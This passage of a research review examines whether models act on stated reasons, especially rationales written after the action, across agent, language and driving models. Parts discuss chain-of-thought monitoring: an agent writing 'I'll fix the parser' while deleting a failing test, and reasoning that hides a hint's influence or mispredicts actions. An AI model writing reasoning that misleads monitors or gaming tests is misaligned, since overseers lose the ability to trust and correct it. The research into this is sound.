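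The 70 percent figure is the best of four results. Llama-3.1-8B reached 56.4 percent, Qwen3-14B 52.6 percent and Qwen3-8B 50.0 percent. Small narrators probably gain more because their ordinary reasons are worse.

A different kind of training made the reasons worse. Qwen3-8B learned to write a thought and a remark from the conversation alone, and was rewarded only for how closely the remark matched the real one. When the student received these thoughts as reasons in its examples, it won 38.4 percent of comparisons against the student given ordinary reasons, and 18.6 percent for Scalia.

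Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning to reproduce actions does not by itself produce reasons that help another model. That seems right, but the two kinds of training also differed in what the prompt included. The model trained to reproduce actions was not given the real remark, so its thought could lead to a different remark from the one paired with it in the example. A student model would have trouble learning from such a pair, whatever the reward.

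### A reason that reconstructs the action can still be false

According to Zhu and colleagues, success at reconstruction "does not establish that a selected trace recovers the user's true latent reasoning". For example, suppose the café customer was just thirsty and asked for the first drink on the menu, which was orange juice. The true reason, thirst, would lead the second model to order water, so the false reason "I like orange juice" would be selected instead. If the next café's menu starts with lemonade, the false reason will also mislead a student that has to predict the order.

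Reconstruction favors reasons that come close to naming the action, as do filters based on the action's probability. Recon instructs its narrator not to reveal the remark, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such instructions help little.

True reasons may still be more useful than invented ones. In a side experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the podcast hosts with GPT-5-mini, whose written reasoning they could record. In 56.4 percent of the 307 comparisons that did not end in a tie, a Qwen3-8B student given this reasoning in its examples beat one given Qwen's ordinary reconstructions. The experiment did not test whether the reasons Recon selects are any closer to GPT-5-mini's own.

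### Trying a rationale on similar problems

*From Observation to Intervention* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a rationale helps with problems other than the one it was written for. The rationales are a model's explanations of its own answers, mostly to problems in mathematics and logic. Rationales are usually filtered only by whether the final answer is correct, as in STaR.

Suppose two boxes hold two pens each, and the rationale is "Add 2 and 2 to get 4 pens." The answer is correct, so the usual filter keeps it. But for three boxes of five pens, the same method gives 8 instead of 15. To catch such cases automatically, the team's method, ECI2D, works as follows:

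1. A language model turns the rationale into a short program.
2. Software finds *N* training problems with the same logical structure, usually three.
3. A language model replaces the numbers in the program with those of each similar problem and leaves the method unchanged.
4. Software runs the programs and keeps the rationale if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold.

The student receives the surviving rationales, with their programs, as examples. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The middle column uses the same format as ECI2D, with programs, but selects examples only by whether the answer is correct:

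| Test | Correct answer only | Correct answer only, with programs | ECI2D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 91.58 | 84.93 | 91.74 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 93.90 | 92.00 | 95.50 |
| GSM-Symbolic (altered GSM8K problems) | 86.54 | 86.24 | 89.80 |
| GSM-Symbolic, hardest version | 58.12 | 62.10 | 65.28 |
| DROP (reading questions, many with numbers) | 72.73 | 79.24 | 80.54 |

Ye and colleagues emphasize the gain of just over 7 points on the hardest version of GSM-Symbolic. Adding programs to the examples produced more than half of that gain, and the selection added about 3 points. On GSM8K, adding programs hurt performance, and the selection made up for the loss. ECI2D kept 57 percent of the mathematics examples, while the filter that checks only answers kept 93 percent.

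Results got worse when a rationale had to pass on five similar problems instead of three. Qwen's score on the hardest version fell to 56.32 percent, and the student did worse than with the ordinary filter on all five mathematics tests. Ye and colleagues suggest that some of the added problems were less similar, so good rationales failed the check and the examples became less varied. Still, if most of the benefit came from removing misleading rationales, a stricter filter shouldn't lower scores this much.

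They treat a rationale's transfer as a sign that it is faithful, though not a sufficient one. Even this may overstate what transfer shows. If the model did add 2 and 2, the discarded rationale faithfully described a bad method. A model could also remember an answer and write down a correct method it never used, and this rationale would pass. The test finds reasoning that is correct for a type of problem, which is valuable in an example, but it is weak evidence of how the model got its answer.

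The idea might suit narrations better than mathematics, because the goal of a narration can be to describe one person's habits. A developer could test the reason given for one café order by using it to predict the same customer's orders elsewhere. "I like orange juice" would fail this test if the customer kept choosing whatever came first on the menu.

### Agent memories

Some agents keep records of earlier attempts and consult them during new ones. In *AdaMEM* (2026), an agent retrieves past runs at every step and writes a short strategy from them before it acts. The agent did worse when it received the raw runs without the strategy. When it wrote strategies without the retrieved runs, they often rested on misunderstandings of what the environment had returned. Because the agent writes each strategy for its current situation, it avoids one problem with stored rationales, which is that the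 narrator wrote them for a different situation.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, had agents retry command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 after reading about their own first attempt. Some read the raw record. Others read an analysis by Gemini 3 Flash, which divides the attempt into subtasks and lists what failed, what worked and what remains to be done. Gemini did not know whether the attempt had succeeded. The table gives the success rates in percent:

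| Agent | First attempt | Retry with the raw record | Retry with the analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 44.57 | 38.58 | 52.43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.44 | 63.79 | 73.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.54 | 72.28 | 75.66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.33 | 46.07 | 50.94 |

In one task, an agent had found two fragments of a password but never wrote the password to the required file. Kimi finished the task in three steps when given the analysis, but with the other kinds of feedback it took 25 to 47 steps and produced no file.

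This comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because the analysis also shortens and reorganizes the record. Most of the analysis is about what happened, which a developer can check against the record. Much less of it is about why the agent chose each command.

Removing only the reasoning can even help. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning from its prompt raised its average reward on 80 tasks from 0.627 to 0.718, and deleting only selected parts raised it to 0.738. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Saved reasoning helped an agent that did not otherwise reason, but it went out of date when the situation changed, and reasoning anew at each step prevented far more errors. Both studies concern an agent's own reasoning during a single task. A rationale retrieved from someone else's task is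 likely to fit the current situation even less well.

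## After training, do students act on the reasons they state?

Suppose a student has trained on the programmer's commands together with the narrator's sentence about old settings. Before each restart, it now writes that the server may still be using the old settings. The programmer never had this thought, but the student may act on it, and would then leave the server running when the settings are already current. Or the student may have learned the sentence and the restart as two separate habits, and would then restart the server even when the settings are already current.

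A student can learn to state a reason without acting on it even when the reason in its training data is true. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the narrator correctly gives the pedestrian as the reason. The student could learn to write about pedestrians while its braking depends on the painted crosswalk.

After training, a student may or may not act on the reasons it states. It learns to predict the action from the history and the reason, and if the history is enough to predict the action, it gains little by also using the reason. A narrator that has seen the action may leave hints about it in the reason, which would make the reason more useful to the student during training. So we can't assume that invented reasons influence a student less than true ones. From here on, "faithful" means faithful to the student's own process.

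### Reading a model's reasoning to check its conduct

A developer might read a coding agent's reasoning to stop it from deleting a failing test. If the reasoning influences the agent's commands, the plan to delete the test may well appear in the text first. Otherwise, the agent can write "I'll fix the parser" and delete the test anyway.

Narrations could make this worse, because narrators give sensible reasons for bad actions as well as good ones, as o4-mini did for He and colleagues' web agents. A student trained on such steps sees a sensible reason followed by a bad action, the combination that a reader of its reasoning is most likely to miss.

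The answer also matters to people who want to correct a model by changing its written reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues' robot did better when a person's remark changed its written reasoning, so the text very probably affected its movements.

### Better driving without better reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "functional" if it improves a model's performance, whether or not it is faithful.

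The researchers first compared two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which was trained on reasons supplied by labelers working from recorded drives. One version had only learned to imitate the labeled drives, and the other had also gone through reinforcement learning. An annotator read both versions' reasoning for 200 scenes and noted whether the two differed in substance and whether each matched the camera image. Separately, the researchers measured which version's path was closer to the driver's.

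Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably in scenes where it also improved the model's reasoning. But paths also improved in scenes that the model misdescribed both before and after this training, and even in scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier reasoning. When the reasoning was of similar quality before and after, errors in how far the car traveled fell by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning matched the scene.

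Foutter and colleagues call the link between driving and reasoning inconclusive, which seems right. Splitting 200 scenes into six groups leaves some groups small. The later version may also have become better at turning the same text into a path, in which case the text could still matter.

### Five checks and a critic

Foutter and colleagues had Gemini write reasons for recorded drives to train their own driving model. They gave Gemini the path the car took over the next six seconds, so these reasons are action-conditioned, although the prompt prohibited mentioning the path in the justification. The student learned to output a description of the scene, a justification, the name of a maneuver, and then a path.

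Suppose a cyclist is riding in the lane ahead. The researchers check five links:

1. The description matches the camera image, so it mentions the cyclist.
2. The justification follows from the description. For example, the car should slow down to leave the cyclist room.
3. The maneuver fits the justification, so the model chooses to yield.
4. The path carries out the maneuver.
5. The path does what the justification calls for, so the car actually slows down.

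To turn these checks into a training signal, the researchers trained a small vision-language model, called Pinocchio, as a critic. It learned to reproduce Gemini's judgments of the five links in 40,000 examples, some with contradictions the researchers had planted. Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of examples, depending on the link. On new examples, Pinocchio's accuracy was 87 percent overall but only 78 percent on the second link.

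The student then trained by reinforcement learning on a reward that combines two main terms:

−(path error) + Σ λ · log *c*(*u*, *v*)

Here *c*(*u*, *v*) is the critic's probability that two linked parts are consistent, the sum covers the five links, and λ sets their weight. If the critic gives every link a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.53. If one link drops to 0.1, they add up to −2.72, so a single clear contradiction penalizes the student heavily.

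The table compares the result with other rewards on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data. Path error is in meters, and the other columns give the percentage of outputs that passed, with Gemini as the judge:

| Training | Path error | Path fits maneuver | Path fits justification | All five links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 60.1 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
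| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 43.4 |
| Reward for text that predicts the path | 5.55 | 51.6 | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Reward for reasoning that agrees with the reference text | 4.28 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 57.5 |
| Reward from the critic | 4.32 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 61.4 |

Foutter and colleagues report that their method improves faithfulness by 4 and 18 percent. These are percentage points, since the method scored 61.4, compared with 57.5 and 43.4. But its path error was about 4 percent higher than with a reward for accurate paths alone.

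The first row is the most relevant to narrations. After the student was trained to imitate reasons written with the path already known, its driving matched its own stated reasons less than half the time. No student was trained on reasons written before the action, so we can't tell whether writing them afterward caused the mismatch.

Rewarding text for how well it predicted the path made consistency slightly worse. The same measure also did badly as a filter on command-line reasoning. Rewarding accurate paths raised consistency by almost 16 points without any reward for the reasoning, perhaps because sensible driving agrees more often with sensible text.

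Gemini wrote the reference reasons, supplied the critic's labels and judged the results, so part of the critic's advantage may reflect Gemini's preferences. Those preferences are unlikely to explain an 18-point gain, given the agreement with human annotators, but they could matter for a 4-point gain.

### Hazards added to the picture

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add dangers such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes. In one scene with a cyclist, the student rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote a plan to yield but steered without slowing. The student trained with the critic wrote that it should brake and then braked.

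Overall, the critic's student gave appropriate reasoning and chose an appropriate path, with the two properly connected, in 7.6 percent of scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement reflects about five scenes compared with three.

Even the five scenes are weak evidence that the reasoning guided the car. The student's text responded to the hazard in 12 scenes and its path responded in 21. If the two were unrelated, both would respond in about four scenes (12 × 21 / 66), although Gemini's joint test was stricter than just requiring both to respond. The 21 appropriate paths are more encouraging, since the student rewarded only for accurate paths had 16 and Alpamayo-1.5 had 10. In most of the 21 scenes, though, the car did the right thing without a matching explanation.

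### Why a consistent text can still be idle

Two students could both write "a pedestrian is crossing, so I will slow down" and then slow down. The first student's braking depends on the sentence, but in the second, the camera image produces the sentence and the braking separately. Both would pass all five checks in every ordinary scene. Only a test that changes the sentence but keeps the image the same would distinguish them.

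Foutter and colleagues' stricter definition uses this test. If someone replaces the maneuver "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, and the image must have no other way to restore the original path. They prove that, with a perfect judge, any model that meets this definition passes every consistency check. A model that passes every check can still fail the definition.

The definition seems too strict for driving. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the curb is, so a competent driver also has to use the image. A more reasonable definition would require the text to influence the path in the way its meaning implies.

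Text must be consistent with an action to describe it accurately, but it can influence the action without being consistent with it. For example, a model that sped up whenever it wrote "slow down" would depend heavily on its text, but the text would mislead readers.

### Changing the text and watching the car

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning that four driving models had written, then had each model produce a new path from the edited text and the same images. In one edit, they gave a model that had planned to move left around a truck text about moving right.

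Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so they also measured how far the path moved after a harmless paraphrase and subtracted that. The table gives the remaining movement in meters, averaged along the path, for three of the models on NVIDIA's recordings. The last row, for comparison, gives the full movement when the models received blank camera images:

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
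| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Use a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Reverse the decision with a template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA needed some text but was not very sensitive to its meaning. The fourth model, ORION, was similar, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Each of the three changes of meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5, with 14 to 19 percent of the effect of blanking its cameras.

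Manalu and colleagues consider even this a weak link. Whether it is weak depends on how far the new text requires the path to move, and going around a parked truck may take only half a meter. Their measure also records only how far the path moved, so it can't be used to tell whether the path moved as the new text required.

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had almost no effect, but false reasoning moved the car by more than half a meter. Testing only deletion would therefore have missed the text's influence. The images are probably enough to determine the path in most cases, so the text adds little when it agrees with them but can still change the path when it doesn't. Similarly, at the earlier junction, the red light and the pedestrian were each enough to stop the car.

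Manalu and colleagues also checked whether cars went to the side named in the models' unedited reasoning. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 scenes in another, slightly worse than chance. AutoVLA's path usually matched its text, even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may produce both the text and the turn.

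The test is somewhat unfair to Alpamayo, which often describes small movements within a lane. On a road that curves right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started. But curves should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's median endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by one centimeter.

In a further experiment, the researchers edited the camera images to erase the object that a model had given as its reason. The models stopped mentioning the object in every case, but their paths didn't always change with the text. After the researchers erased a stopped truck, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed nearly the same.

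For the two Alpamayo models, this is direct evidence about students trained on reasons written after the action. Such reasons can influence a student, but a reader can't rely on them to predict which way the car will go. *ARC* found that the motion component of a robot model placed little attention on words, which is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. None of this shows that reasons written before the action would have worked better.

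### Answering questions about causes

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared what models know about the causes in a scene with how well they drive in *CausalDriveBench*. If a car drives through a green light past a parked van and a pedestrian on the sidewalk, for example, the light is a cause of its behavior, the pedestrian could become one by stepping into the road, and the van is irrelevant. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such differences.

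Across ten driving models and three general ones, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path error (*r* = −0.1). Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and driving are decoupled. With only 13 models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The correlation also compares different models, so it doesn't show whether any one model follows the reasoning it writes. A model could follow its reasoning closely or ignore it, however well it answers the questions.

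Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 percent of the questions correctly, which is below chance, while the general model it was built on answered 70.6 percent correctly. Training on labeled reasons evidently didn't make it better at questions about causes. Some of the drop may come from trouble with the answer format, because unreadable answers counted as wrong.

Chembu and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with contradictory text, but only in one scene. Alpamayo-1.5's path there stayed the same whichever input the researchers masked, so the text had no effect on it. Manalu and colleagues found an average effect on this model across hundreds of scenes, so that one scene is weak evidence of how it usually behaves. The 13 models trained on many kinds of text, so the overall correlation is only indirect evidence about after-the-fact reasons.

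### Language models that imitate reasoning

Researchers can ask a language model for an answer before it reasons, then check whether the answer changes afterward. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, testing eight models on multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and science. Distilled reasoning models, which had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, changed their first answer 65 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24 percent for models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

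So a student trained to imitate another model's reasoning can depend heavily on its own reasoning. But the distilled models were much less certain at the start, so some of their first answers may have been little better than guesses. Their confidence in the final answer tended to jump near the end of the reasoning, often at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary, but the jump could also occur because the last step states the answer.

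Some prompts also included misleading hints, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favored a particular option. Two of the distilled models often reached the professor's answer through their reasoning without mentioning the hint's effect, so their text influenced the answer but left out an important cause. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes did the opposite. They mentioned the hint, but their confidence was already high before they wrote anything.

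This evidence is indirect, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning before its answers. A student trained on explanations written after the fact could behave differently, particularly if it learns to state its answer early, as Lee and colleagues' student did.

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 20,356 medical reasoning texts written by a teacher model. The teacher first tried each exam question unaided and was given the correct option only if it couldn't produce enough correct solutions. It wrote 870 of the texts with the answer provided.

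After training, the student was less sure of its answer before it started reasoning (the average probability fell from 0.75 to 0.64), and it settled on an answer later in its reasoning. This counts against the idea that it had learned to decide first and justify afterward, though it doesn't prove that the content of each step mattered.

The reasoning also became less accurate, even as the answers improved. Training raised the student's accuracy from 74.7 to 84.1 percent, measured by the most common of its 64 answers to each question. The share of reasoning steps with factual errors rose by an average of 16.1 percentage points across questions. Two clinical experts who didn't know which model had written each step found increases of about 13 points. In one case, the student chose the right answer both before and after training, but after training it confused the kidney's ability to dilute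 urine with its ability to concentrate it.

The researchers then retrained the student without the 870 answer-conditioned texts. On the first 500 questions, the increase in errors shrank from 16.0 to 11.8 points, so removing 4 percent of the training text eliminated about a quarter of the increase. Those texts also covered the questions the teacher found hardest, which may explain part of the effect. The false step is still a problem for a doctor who reads the reasoning, even if it didn't influence the answer.

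### Inserting flawed reasoning

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) puts a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. The model passes if the argument changes its reasoning or answer and if its text is coherent both with and without the inserted argument. It may change position partway through if it explains what was wrong. Across twelve reasoning models and seven kinds of task, 49.7 percent of the outputs failed. Most failures were contradictions, such as accepting the flawed argument and then giving a different answer without explanation.

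They also compared the same models at different stages of training. MiMo-7B passed 59.3 percent of the time before supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, 60.1 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and 46.3 percent after both. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 65.9, 61.4 and 50.9 percent. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed MiMo-7B's score, which was 58.7 percent.

Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct answer in the right format, regardless of the reasoning before it. The version of Alpamayo trained with reinforcement learning responded more to the meaning of its text. NVIDIA's training method also rewards agreement between the text and the path, which may explain the difference.

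A lower score isn't always bad. Under the formal definition, a model also fails if it openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer, because its final answer hasn't changed. A model that gets better at catching errors could therefore score lower. Han and colleagues didn't compare reasoning written before an answer with reasoning written after it, so their results are also only indirect evidence about narrations.

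### Replacing an agent's reason

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, tested an agent that had trained without any written rationales. During training, it saw an expert's action next to one that the untrained model had proposed, reasoned about them in its own words, and earned a reward for picking the expert's. The researchers then tested it on 400 new pairs of household actions. In one condition they removed its reasoning, and in another they replaced it with a plausible argument for the wrong action. All figures are percentages:

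| Condition | Original Qwen3-8B | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own reasoning, correct choice | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| No reasoning, correct choice | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Wrong reasoning, correct choice | 2.25 | 50.75 |
| Wrong reasoning, follows it | 81.75 | 28.25 |

Removing the reasoning lowered the trained agent's score by less than 6 points, while wrong reasoning lowered it by nearly 36. As with Alpamayo-1.5, testing only deletion would have made the reasoning look much less influential than it was.

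The trained agent followed the wrong argument far less often than the original model, which makes it a better agent but harder to monitor. The test let it write only its final choice, so whenever it resisted the argument, its text supported one action and it took another. A person reading the text would have mispredicted its action about half the time.

The evidence about narrations is indirect here too, because this agent had no written reasons to imitate. Liu and colleagues also trained comparison agents on reflections that a model wrote after seeing the results of both the expert's action and an alternative, but they ran the replacement test only on the original model and their own agent. Running it on the comparison agents with the same 400 pairs would have shown how far they acted on the kind of after-the-fact reasons they had learned to write.
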